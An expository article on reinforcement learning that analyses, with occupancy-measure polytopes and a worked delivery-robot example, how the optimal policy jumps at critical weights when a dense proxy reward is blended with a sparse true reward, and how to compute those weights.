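# How the optimal policy changes in jumps as a dense proxy reward is given more weight against a sparse true reward

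## What is blended, and how does a policy become a point in a polytope?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts in an environment, each action is followed by a number called a reward, and training shifts the machine's behaviour towards whatever increases the total reward. The resulting rule of behaviour is called a policy. Designers often build the reward from two parts. One part captures what they want but is zero nearly all the time, while the other is an easily computed approximation that supplies a number at almost every step. They add the two parts, using a weight to set how much the approximation counts. As that weight increases, the best policy in the standard mathematical model stays exactly the same over a range of weights, then switches abruptly at certain values, called critical weights. The switches are easiest to understand by picturing every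 policy as a point in a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and the reward as a direction in the same space.

### Why designers mix rewards

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes the usual reward in robotics and in training language models to reason, which is 0 until the system completes the task and 1 at that moment. This reward stays close to what the designers want, but it doesn't show which of the many earlier actions led to the success, so learning is slow or fails.

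*AlphaCNOT* (2026) trains a model to build quantum circuits with few CNOT gates (a basic two-qubit operation). The model succeeds when it turns a given matrix into the identity matrix. If only success were rewarded, an untrained model would have no chance of solving any early episode, so every attempt would earn zero and the model would have nothing to learn from. *AlphaCNOT* therefore first rewards each step according to how many matrix entries still differ from the target, then adds a phase of training on the success reward alone.

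A reward can also be scarce because somebody has to measure it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives expert judgement as an example of a possibly expensive way to evaluate what one really wants. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies this problem in a setting where the reward is available in a small set of labelled environments, but the policy has to succeed in a larger set where it is unavailable.

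Each of these cases has a sparse true reward, R_true, which defines the goal, and a dense proxy reward, R_proxy, which only approximates R_true. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) trains a "teacher" policy on a dense reward until it converges, and warns that this policy may be suboptimal or misaligned with respect to the sparse reward. Designers therefore tend to use both rewards rather than the proxy alone. *SARM2* (2026) compared a sparse success term, a dense term and a mixture of the two on robots that folded shorts and cleaned a whiteboard, and the mixture did best on both tasks.

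### The decision process and the blend

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite version with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. The process starts in state s with probability μ(s). Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this last probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

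A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The discount γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps into the future counts γᵗ times its face value. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

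and an optimal policy is one whose return no other policy exceeds. Under R_true this sum is the true return, and under R_proxy it is the proxy return.

Suppose a delivery robot has two states, Start and Checkpoint, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. At Start, the robot can deliver its parcel directly, which earns a true reward of 10 and ends the episode, or move to Checkpoint, which earns a proxy reward of 2. At Checkpoint, it can deliver the parcel, which also earns a true reward of 10 and ends the episode, or stay, which earns a proxy reward of 1 per step. All other rewards are 0. A designer might have chosen this proxy because robots at the checkpoint are often on their way to a delivery.

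The training reward is a weighted sum of the two, with a blend weight w between 0 and 1:

R_w(s, a) = (1 − w) R_true(s, a) + w R_proxy(s, a).

At w = 0 only the true reward counts, and at w = 1 only the proxy does. For the robot, each way of delivering is worth 10(1 − w), moving is worth 2w, and each step of staying is worth w. With w = 0.2, these are 8, 0.4 and 0.2.

Many papers write this blend with a coefficient of 1 on the true reward. Dividing R_w by 1 − w gives R_true + ρ R_proxy, where the weight ratio ρ is w / (1 − w). Grand-Clément points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The two forms therefore have the same optimal policies for any w below 1. Tsao and colleagues use the ratio form, with a training reward equal to the outcome reward plus λ times a dense term, so λ corresponds to ρ. Karwowski and colleagues use the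 share form, (1 − t) R₀ + t R₁, but to generate proxies at different distances from a true reward rather than as a training recipe. In *SARM2* the coefficient is on the sparse term, so a larger coefficient means less relative weight on the proxy.

Anyone who compares weights between papers has to convert them to the same form first, because a ratio of 0.25 is a share of 0.2, and a ratio of 1 is a share of one half. A weight also means little without the scale of the rewards. If the robot's designer set the rewards at 20 for the checkpoint and 10 for each step of staying, a tenth of the old ratio would produce the same training reward.

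### Counting visits

The return mixes together two things that are better kept apart, namely what the robot does and what each action is worth. The occupancy measure separates them. For every state-action pair it records the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

To get the return back, start from the discounted sum and take the expectation one step at a time. At step t the expected reward is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) × R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over t, and collect everything that stands in front of each R(s, a). What stands there is η(s, a), so

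J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η · R.

Discounting lets us reorder the infinite sum, so the return is the dot product of η, the vector of visits, and the vector of rewards. The return is therefore linear in each, and the return under the blend is (1 − w) times the true return plus w times the proxy return.

This linearity is a real gain, because the return is usually not linear in the policy itself. Suppose the robot moves to the checkpoint with probability p and, once there, stays with probability q at each step. Its true return is

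10(1 − p) + 9p(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q),

which contains products of p and q and a fraction. In terms of visits the same quantity is 10 η(direct) + 10 η(leave). Grand-Clément works through a similar case to show that the return, as a function of the policy's probabilities, need not be concave, so the usual tools of convex optimisation do not apply to it directly.

Papers also differ in how they scale η. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every entry by 1 − γ, so the entries sum to 1 and η becomes a probability distribution. This shrinks all returns by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Grand-Clément leaves the factor out and calls the entries state-action frequencies. The robot's numbers below also omit the factor.

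### The linear program

Not every vector of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. A robot cannot spend time at a checkpoint that it never enters. The exact condition comes from splitting the visits to a state s′ into those at time 0 and those that come later. The expected number at time 0 is μ(s′). Every later visit follows from some action a in some state s one step before, which leads to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the extra step costs one factor of γ. This gives one equation for each state, the flow constraint:

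Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a).

On the left is the discounted time spent in s′, and on the right is the inflow. Finding the best policy then amounts to solving a linear program, that is, maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities:

maximise η · R
subject to the flow constraint for every state s′, and η(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a).

For this to be a faithful translation, every solution of the constraints has to belong to some policy. It does, and the policy is easy to write down. In each state with some visits, take each action in proportion to its share of them:

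π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σ_b η(s, b).

In a state with no visits, π can choose any action. Once π is fixed, the flow constraints become |S| equations in the |S| state totals, with exactly one solution when the discount is below 1. The state totals of the original η and those generated by π both solve these equations, so they are equal. Karwowski and colleagues take this equivalence from a theorem in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs.

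Allowing policies to use memory adds no new points to the polytope. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates a known result that any policy, even one whose choices depend on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state.

The idea goes back to Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, a Cowles Foundation discussion paper. Manne gave the unknowns of a linear program two subscripts, one for the state and one for the decision, and interpreted them as joint probabilities. His 1960 article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, illustrated the method with inventory control. He left open whether it would save any computing, but found the link between dynamic programming and linear programming interesting in its own right. Two years later, Derman's *On Sequential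 Decisions and Markov Chains* showed, for several control problems, that the optimal rules lie in a subclass of rules and that linear programming finds them there.

Most reinforcement learning today does not solve this program explicitly, but it is better suited than other methods to studying blend weights because the reward appears only in the function to maximise. The constraints depend on the starting distribution, the transitions and the discount, so changing w leaves the set of possible η fixed and changes only the direction in which the objective increases. Grand-Clément also gives the dual program, which has one unknown per state, the value of starting there. Its constraints contain the rewards, so its feasible set shifts whenever w changes. Both programs lead to the same optimum, but the one in η shows the effect of w much more clearly. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming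 for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes*, note that linear programming theory also provides methods for working out how sensitive an optimal policy is to changes in the reward. Some recent work, such as *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), treats the occupancy measure rather than the policy as the primary solution of an MDP.

### Flat faces and deterministic corners

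A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, such as a polygon or a cube. The set of occupancy measures is bounded, and therefore a polytope, because the entries of each measure add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 for the robot.

There are |S||A| unknowns and |S| flow constraints. The constraints are independent, because keeping only one action per state leaves the system above, which has exactly one solution. Each constraint therefore removes one dimension, so the polytope lies in a flat space of dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1). The polytope itself can have a lower dimension if no policy can reach some state, because the entries for that state are then always 0.

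A corner, or vertex, of a polytope is a point that does not lie on a line segment between two other points in the polytope. The corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves.

Suppose first that η comes from a deterministic policy and is a weighted average of two achievable points y and z. Neither y nor z has negative entries, so both must be 0 wherever η is 0. In each state the policy visits, η is non-zero for only one action, so y and z can only use that action. Both therefore describe the same behaviour as η, so all three are the same occupancy measure. Since η cannot be a weighted average of two different achievable points, it is a corner.

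Conversely, every corner of the polytope is the point of some deterministic policy. Each corner is the unique best point for some linear function, which here is a reward. Every reward in a finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and since the corner is the only best point, it must be the point of that policy.

Karwowski and colleagues give a more constructive argument for the converse. If the policy for η randomises in some state it visits, choosing one of the actions it uses in each visited state gives a deterministic policy with occupancy measure x. We then subtract from η the largest multiple αx that leaves no entry negative, and divide the remainder by 1 − α to get a vector y. The flow constraints are linear, so y satisfies them too. Since η equals αx + (1 − α)y, it lies strictly between two achievable points and is not a corner. The vector y uses fewer actions than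 η, so repeating the step eventually expresses η as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

The whole polytope is therefore the set of weighted averages of its corners. A weighted average of returns cannot exceed the largest of them, so at least one corner is optimal for any reward, and hence for any blend weight. There are at most |A|^|S| corners, because that is the number of deterministic policies. This number can be huge, but it is finite, whereas w varies continuously.

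### The robot's triangle

The robot has four state-action pairs, so its occupancy measure is a list of four numbers, in the order (direct, move, leave, stay). The robot always begins at Start and never returns there, and it enters the checkpoint by moving or remains there by staying. The flow constraints are

η(direct) + η(move) = 1,
η(leave) + η(stay) = 0.9 η(move) + 0.9 η(stay).

Four unknowns and two equations leave two dimensions, as the formula predicts for two states with two actions each. The state "delivered" has no coordinates because nothing more happens in it and it earns nothing. Tsao and colleagues also treat success as entry into a terminal state with reward 0 from then on. The result about corners still holds when such a state is left out. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves, for a much more general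 class of MDPs, that every finite extreme point comes from a deterministic policy. The "cemetery" is the absorbing state.

Two choices at Start and two at the checkpoint make four deterministic policies, but the polytope has only three distinct corners.

| Corner | direct | move | leave | stay | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
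| Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Linger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11 |

The entries for direct and move add up to 1 in every row. The checkpoint equation is 0 = 0 for Direct, 0.9 = 0.9 for Detour, and 9 = 0.9 + 8.1 for Linger. The 9 is the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, the discounted number of steps a robot spends at the checkpoint if it arrives after one step and never leaves. The returns are dot products with the reward vectors, (10, 0, 10, 0) for the true reward and (0, 2, 0, 1) for the proxy. Detour loses one point of true return because it delivers one step later, and Linger never delivers.

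There is no fourth corner because the first row covers two policies, "deliver directly, and leave if at the checkpoint" and "deliver directly, and stay if at the checkpoint". A robot that delivers directly never reaches the checkpoint, so both have the occupancy measure (1, 0, 0, 0). Mifrani and Noll call such policies equivalent and pick one representative by fixing an arbitrary action in the unreachable states. An optimum of the linear program therefore doesn't constrain what the robot would do if someone carried it to the checkpoint. Grand-Clément reserves the term "uniformly optimal" for policies that are best from every starting state, which is a stronger requirement.

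Policies that randomise fill the rest of the triangle. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every decision has the occupancy measure (1/2, 1/2, 9/22, 9/22). This is a mixture of 11/22 Direct, 10/22 Detour and 1/22 Linger, with a true return of about 9.09 and a proxy return of about 1.41. Linger's share is small because the robot rarely stays for long, even though it stays as often as it leaves. Averaging policies' action probabilities therefore does not generally average their occupancy measures.

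*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies several objectives as linear functions on one such polytope. It uses long-run average costs instead of discounted rewards, and proves that corners joined by an edge belong to policies that differ in exactly one state. The robot's policies fit this pattern. Detour and Linger differ only at the checkpoint, and Direct is compatible with either choice there, so it differs from each of them only at Start.

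Their approach also suggests a simpler drawing, which plots each policy by its true return and proxy return instead of by four coordinates. Both returns are linear in η, so the triangle becomes another triangle, with corners at (10, 0), (9, 2) and (0, 11). Luo and Pappas note that a corner of the original polytope can disappear in such a drawing, but here all three remain. Detour is still a corner because mixing the points for Direct and Linger in the proportion nine to one matches its true return of 9 but gives a proxy return of only 1.1, compared with Detour's 2.

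## Why does the best policy stay fixed over a range of weights and then jump?

Each corner of the robot's triangle has a fixed true return T and a fixed proxy return P. Changing the blend weight w leaves both numbers alone and changes only how much each one counts:

J_w(π) = (1 − w) T(π) + w P(π).

This is a straight line when plotted against w. It runs from the policy's true return at w = 0 to its proxy return at w = 1. The robot's three policies give the lines 10 − 10w for Direct, 9 − 7w for Detour and 11w for Linger.

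The best return at a given weight is the height of the highest line there. Direct is highest until w = 1/3, where it crosses Detour (10 − 10w = 9 − 7w). Detour is then highest until w = 1/2, where it crosses Linger (9 − 7w = 11w), and Linger is highest after that. Direct and Linger also cross at w = 10/21, or about 0.48, but this doesn't affect the best policy because both are at 5.24 there while Detour is at 5.67.

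| Blend weight | Best policy | Blended return | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | Direct | 10 − 10w | 10 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Detour | 9 − 7w | 9 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | Linger | 11w | 0 | 11 |

The path along the top of all the lines is their upper envelope. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) draw the same picture for any decision process with two rewards in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. The envelope is piecewise linear because it consists of pieces of finitely many lines. It is continuous because one line can only overtake another where they meet. It is also convex (its slope never decreases) because a line that overtakes another must have the greater slope. The robot's slopes are −10, −7 and 11. Randomised policies add nothing to the envelope, since their lines are weighted averages of the corners' lines.

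So the optimal value changes smoothly except at a few kinks, and the optimal policy changes only at those kinks. The policy's true return drops in steps from 10 to 9 to 0 as the proxy reward is given more weight.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) applies these intervals to schizophrenia treatment. A doctor may have to trade fewer symptoms against better day-to-day functioning, and patients differ in how they weigh the two. The method reports the range of weights for which each treatment is best, instead of asking each patient for an exact weight. In one example, four actions score (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4) on the two rewards. The first three are each best over some range, with switches when the weight on the second reward is 3/7 and 3/4. The fourth is never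 best, because the second beats it on both scores.

Lizotte and colleagues calculate the envelope backwards from the last decision, one state at a time, and the same method shows which of the robot's decisions changes at each kink. At the checkpoint, leaving is worth 10(1 − w) and staying forever is worth 10w, so staying becomes the better choice above w = 1/2. At Start, delivering directly is worth 10(1 − w), and moving is worth 2w plus 0.9 times the better of the two checkpoint values, so moving becomes the better choice above w = 1/3. The envelope stays convex as long as each state has its own entry in a table. Lizotte and colleagues show that it can lose its convexity when a linear regression estimates the values instead, which makes sense because a regression can give some of the later values negative weights.

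### True return can only go down

The robot's staircase descends, and the same is true of every finite MDP. The proof is easiest with the weight ratio ρ = w / (1 − w), which rises whenever w rises. Take two weights with ratios ρ₁ < ρ₂. Let the policy that is optimal at the first have returns T₁ and P₁, and let the policy that is optimal at the second have returns T₂ and P₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

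T₁ + ρ₁P₁ ≥ T₂ + ρ₁P₂
T₂ + ρ₂P₂ ≥ T₁ + ρ₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the true returns and leaves

(ρ₂ − ρ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0.

Since ρ₂ is larger than ρ₁, P₂ must be at least P₁, so the proxy return never falls. The first inequality then gives

T₁ − T₂ ≥ ρ₁(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0,

so the true return never rises. If the second weight is w = 1, the ratio is infinite, but there the second policy maximises the proxy return outright, so P₂ ≥ P₁ holds anyway and the last step still works.

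The second inequality also gives an upper bound on the loss, T₁ − T₂ ≤ ρ₂(P₂ − P₁). As the two weights approach a critical weight from opposite sides, the lower and upper bounds converge, so the true return lost at the critical weight equals the proxy return gained multiplied by the weight ratio there. At w = 1/3 the ratio is 1/2, and the robot loses 1 unit of true return and gains 2 units of proxy return. At w = 1/2 the ratio is 1, and it loses 9 units of true return and gains 9 units of proxy return.

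So a jump at any weight strictly between 0 and 1 lowers the true return, unless the old and new policies have exactly the same two returns. But no true return is lost while the proxy weight is small enough. A finite MDP has finitely many corners, so every corner that falls short of the best true return does so by at least some fixed amount, and at a small enough weight the proxy reward cannot make up the difference. For the robot, that amount is the one point between Direct and Detour. If several policies tie for the best true return, a small proxy weight favours the one with the highest proxy return.

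Under exact optimisation, increasing the proxy weight w does not lower the true return until w passes the first harmful weight w*, which is 1/3 for the robot. The true return is lower at every weight above w* than at any weight below it.

The same stepwise changes occur in communication systems. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies sensors that share a limited channel, with a trade-off between the cost of acting on outdated information and the cost of transmitting. As the multiplier on the transmission cost rises, the average amount of transmission falls in steps and the cost of wrong actions rises in steps. Because this problem minimises costs, the optimum follows the lowest line instead of the highest, so the curve is concave instead of convex.

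Tuning the weight by trial and error is awkward when the policy changes in jumps. Somebody who tests the robot at w = 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 gets a true return of 9 each time and might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters, but at 0.55 the true return is 0. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual cycle of adjusting a reward, training and checking the result "semi-blind". They point out that doubling the reward for power output won't necessarily double the power that a trained controller produces.

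### The reward's path through the normal cones

We can also use the polytope to see the jumps by keeping the policies fixed and varying the reward. The normal cone of a corner is the set of reward vectors for which that corner is optimal. It is a cone because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. It is convex because a corner that is optimal for two rewards is also optimal for their sum.

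As w rises from 0 to 1, the blended reward R_w moves in a straight line from R_true to R_proxy. The rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a convex set, and a straight line crosses a convex set in at most one unbroken stretch. Each policy is therefore optimal over at most one interval of weights, and once it stops being optimal, it cannot become optimal again at a higher weight.

The robot's cones are simple enough to write down. Direct is optimal when

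R(direct) ≥ R(move) + 0.9 R(leave) and R(direct) ≥ R(move) + 9 R(stay),

where the right-hand sides are the returns of Detour and Linger. Under the blend, R(direct) and R(leave) are both 10(1 − w), R(move) is 2w and R(stay) is w. The first condition fails once w passes 1/3 and the second once w passes 10/21, so the reward leaves Direct's cone through the boundary with Detour's. Detour beats Linger when R(leave) ≥ 10 R(stay), which becomes 10(1 − w) ≥ 10w and fails once w passes 1/2.

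*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) uses these cones to study problems whose rewards change from one episode to the next. Together the cones form the "normal fan" of the polytope, and the boundaries between them are its walls. The optimal policy stays the same however much the reward changes within a cone, but it can change when the reward crosses a wall, even by a tiny amount. In the robot example, Linger stays optimal from w = 0.52 to w = 1, although the reward for a delivery drops from 4.8 to 0. Between w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, the reward for a delivery drops only from 5.1 to 4.9, but the true return of the optimal policy drops from 9 to 0.

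The size of a reward change is therefore a poor guide to its consequences. Hidajat shows this with pairs of decision processes that last H steps. In each pair, one reward entry changes by the same amount in both processes, but keeping the old policy loses H − 1 times as much reward in one as in the other. The loss is larger in the process where the change affects an early decision and so changes everything after it.

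A small change to the policy can cause a large drop. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) consider discounted rewards and a process that can start in any state. They prove that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring deterministic policies on the Pareto front differ in the action they take in just one state. (The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy can improve on in one return without doing worse in another.) A typical jump therefore changes the action in only one state. At w = 1/2, the robot switches from leaving the checkpoint to staying there, and it loses all 9 points because it repeats that choice at every step.

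### Exactly at a critical weight

At w = 1/3, Direct and Detour both have a blended return of 6.67. Any mixture of the two has the same blended return, so every point on the edge between them is optimal. At w = 1/2, the same holds for Detour and Linger, with a blended return of 5.5. The optimal policies at that weight have true returns anywhere from 0 to 9, and the training reward doesn't distinguish between them. The policy the solver returns depends on how it breaks ties, perhaps only on the order in which it lists the actions.

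The robot can mix two policies by picking one at random at the start and following it to the end, or by randomising in the one state where they differ. The two methods need different probabilities to achieve the same return. Picking Detour or Linger with equal probability at the start gives a true return of 4.5. To achieve that by randomising at the checkpoint, the robot has to stay with probability 10/11 at each step, because Linger makes ten times as many discounted visits to the checkpoint as Detour. Luo and Pappas give a closed formula for this conversion in the average-cost case, where it also depends on how often each policy visits the state where they differ.

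Mixing two policies helps when a designer wants a result that falls between two steps. Suppose the robot needs a proxy return of at least 5. No weight below 1/2 achieves this, and every weight above 1/2 produces Linger, whose true return is 0. Choosing Detour two-thirds of the time and Linger one-third of the time gives a proxy return of exactly 5 and a true return of 6. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* similarly finds that when transmissions are limited and no deterministic policy on the staircase meets the limit exactly, the best policy is a mixture of the two on either side of a step.

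Roijers and colleagues warn that only neighbours on the envelope should be mixed. An even mixture of Direct and Linger has a true return of 5 and a proxy return of 5.5, but a mixture of Detour and Linger with the same true return has a proxy return of 6.

Because of these ties, infinitely many policies are optimal at some weight, but we don't need them all. Roijers and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of such policies that contains at least one optimal policy for every weight. For any weight, at least one corner is optimal, so deterministic policies are enough to form a convex coverage set. For the robot, Direct, Detour and Linger form one. Once we have the pair of returns for each of these three policies, finding the best policy for a new weight takes three multiplications by w and three by 1 − w, with no further training.

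### Compromises that are optimal at no weight

A policy whose line lies below the envelope everywhere is not optimal at any weight. Nothing is lost if the policy is worse than another on both scores, like the fourth action in the medical illustration. But a sensible compromise can also lie below the envelope everywhere. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves two kinds of customer. But if its yields are low enough, one of the other two sites earns more at any pair of prices, so no weighted sum can represent the owner's preference.

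Giving the robot a proxy reward of 0.5 instead of 2 for moving to the checkpoint has the same effect. Detour then has a true return of 9 and a proxy return of 0.5, and Linger has 0 and 9.5. Among deterministic policies, Detour is still a reasonable compromise because it has more proxy return than Direct and far more true return than Linger. But choosing Direct nine times out of ten and Linger otherwise gives the same true return of 9 and a higher proxy return of 0.95. Detour's line is therefore below the envelope at every weight.

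With this change, Direct remains optimal up to w = 20/39, or about 0.51, and then Linger replaces it. The first harmful weight is higher than the original 1/3, but the first drop in true reward is now from 10 to 0 instead of from 10 to 9. A designer who raised the weight gradually would have had a mild warning at 1/3 with the original proxy, but would have no warning before the drop to 0 with the altered one.

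Detour is still a corner of the polytope, and a reward of 1 for leaving the checkpoint and 0 for everything else would make it the only optimal policy. But blending R_true and R_proxy only produces rewards on the line segment between them, and with the smaller checkpoint reward, this segment doesn't pass through the cone of rewards that make Detour optimal.

### Continuous values and discontinuous policies

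Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a more general version of this contrast that covers any small change in a reward, not only a change of blend weight. The analysis starts from the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If no entry of the reward changes by more than d, no optimal action value changes by more than d / (1 − γ).

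Let D be the largest change in any action value. An action value is the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. The immediate reward changes by at most d and the discounted next-state value by at most γD, so D ≤ d + γD. Rearranging gives the bound D ≤ d/(1 − γ).

For the robot, changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the largest reward entries by 0.2, so the bound allows the action values to change by up to 2. The optimal value at Start rises by only 0.04, from 5.57 to 5.61. If the robot kept following Detour at w = 0.51, its blended return would be 0.18 below the optimum, but its true return would be 9 instead of 0. Near a critical weight, a small gain in the training objective can therefore come with a large loss in true return.

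Optimal values change continuously with the reward, but the optimal policy can jump. Xu shows that the policy varies continuously around a given reward if every state has a single optimal action for that reward and all rewards close to it. With finitely many actions, this means that the policy stays the same, as it does on the flat parts of the staircase. At a tie, the guarantee is only that an action that is optimal for a sequence of rewards approaching the tie is also optimal at the tie. An action that is optimal at the tie may stop being optimal after the slightest change. At the checkpoint, leaving and staying are both optimal at w = 1/2, but only one of them is optimal on each side of that weight.

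If a reward makes several, but finitely many, actions optimal in some state, any rule that picks a single optimal action in each state is discontinuous at that reward. Xu proves this by taking a tied action that the rule did not pick and raising its optimal action value by a tiny amount ε. Solving the Bellman equation, which links action values to rewards, for the reward gives one that produces the new values. This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the raised action the only optimal one in that state, so the rule must switch to it. Dividing the probability evenly among tied actions doesn't remove the jump, because if m actions tie, the same small change shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half. Xu expects ties and near-ties to be common in language models trained to reason, because many different chains of reasoning can lead to a correct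 answer. Adding a bonus for randomness restores continuity, but the resulting policy is no longer exactly optimal for the original reward.

These results don't always carry over to a blend, because Xu's proof depends on choosing the direction in which the reward changes, whereas adjusting w moves the reward along one fixed line. If the robot had two identical direct routes, they would tie at every weight below 1/3. Changing w would never separate them, although some other change to the reward would. A tie leads to a jump in returns along the blend only if the tied policies have lines with different slopes.

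The policy can also jump in a state that the robot never visits. With the smaller checkpoint reward of 0.5, the best action at the checkpoint still changes at w = 1/2 from leaving to staying, but the robot keeps delivering directly until w reaches 20/39. Between those two weights its true return is still 10, although it would stay at the checkpoint forever if it started there.

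## How are the critical weights computed, and how many can there be?

The robot has only three distinct policies, so we could find its critical weights by drawing three lines. Larger problems have too many policies for this. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a trillion. A better method starts from the policy that is optimal at the current weight and computes which of its decisions will change next.

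### The ratio test

The advantage of an action is the gain in return from taking it once and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy at once. Each state-action pair has one advantage under the true reward, A_true, and another under the proxy, A_proxy. For a fixed policy, returns are linear in the reward, so the advantage under the blend R_true + ρ R_proxy is

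A_true(s, a) + ρ A_proxy(s, a).

If this sum is at most 0 for every pair, the policy is optimal at ρ. The reason is an identity that compares the current policy π with any other policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ η′(s, a) A(s, a).

Here η′ is the occupancy measure of π′, and A is the advantage relative to π. Each action π′ takes changes its return relative to π by that action's advantage, and η′ is how often this happens. Since η′ has no negative entries, π′ can do better than π only if some advantage is positive.

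Now let ρ rise from a value at which π is optimal. A pair with A_proxy at or below 0 cannot become attractive, because its sum stays the same or falls. A pair with A_proxy above 0 becomes attractive once ρ passes −A_true / A_proxy. The policy therefore passes the test up to

ρ_next = the minimum of −A_true(s, a) / A_proxy(s, a) over all pairs with A_proxy(s, a) > 0.

This ratio is the true return lost for each unit of proxy return gained by changing an action. The action with the lowest ratio changes first.

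At w = 0, the robot delivers directly, and it would leave the checkpoint if it were there. This policy earns a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 0 from either state. Moving to the checkpoint instead gives 9 and 2, so its advantages are (−1, 2). Staying at the checkpoint for one step and then leaving gives 9 and 1, so its advantages are (−1, 1). The ratios of true return lost to proxy return gained are therefore 1/2 and 1. As w increases, the policy first changes at the smaller ratio, ρ = 1/2, which corresponds to w = 1/3.

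The policy is now Detour, in which the robot moves to the checkpoint and then leaves. Delivering directly has advantages (1, −2) relative to Detour, so it cannot become optimal again as ρ rises. Staying still has advantages (−1, 1), so the policy switches to Linger at ρ = 1, or w = 1/2. Relative to Linger, leaving has advantages (10, −10) and delivering directly has (10, −11). No action has a positive proxy advantage, so Linger remains optimal up to w = 1.

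The advantage of −1 is the loss in true return from staying once. Linger stays 9 times, counted with discounting, so switching to it lowers the true return by 9 points.

### The sweep from w = 0

Repeating the ratio test gives an algorithm that finds every critical weight in order:

1. Find a policy that is optimal for R_true from every state. If several tie, take one with the highest proxy return from every state.
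2. Compute all its advantages under each of the two rewards.
3. If no pair has a positive proxy advantage, stop. The policy is optimal up to w = 1.
4. Otherwise, find the pair with the smallest −A_true / A_proxy. Record this ratio as ρ, and record the weight w = ρ / (1 + ρ).
5. Switch to that action in that state, and go back to step 2.

At the recorded ratio, the new action has a blended advantage of 0, so the new policy ties with the old one. Every action outside the tie has a negative blended advantage, which stays negative if ρ rises slightly. The new policy is therefore optimal over an interval that starts at the recorded ratio.

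If several pairs share the smallest ratio, switching them one by one could in principle cycle through the same policies forever. A safe alternative is to keep only the actions whose blended advantage is 0 at that ratio, then find the policy over those actions with the highest proxy return. This is an ordinary single-reward problem.

The sweep is a version of the parametric simplex method, usually credited to a 1955 article by Saul Gass and Thomas Saaty. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving along the edges of the polytope from corner to corner. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the parametric version to occupancy measures. Their two objectives are the returns under the best guess of the rewards and under the worst rewards that might be correct. Their rule picks the variable with the largest ratio of two "reduced costs",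 which are advantages with the sign reversed. This ratio is the reciprocal of the one above, so the rule selects the same action.

Each round computes the current policy's values under both rewards by solving two systems of |S| linear equations with the same coefficients, then performs at most |S|(|A| − 1) divisions. A single round therefore takes little computation, and the total computation depends on the number of rounds. Xu and Mannor note that this number can be exponential in theory, although the method works well in practice.

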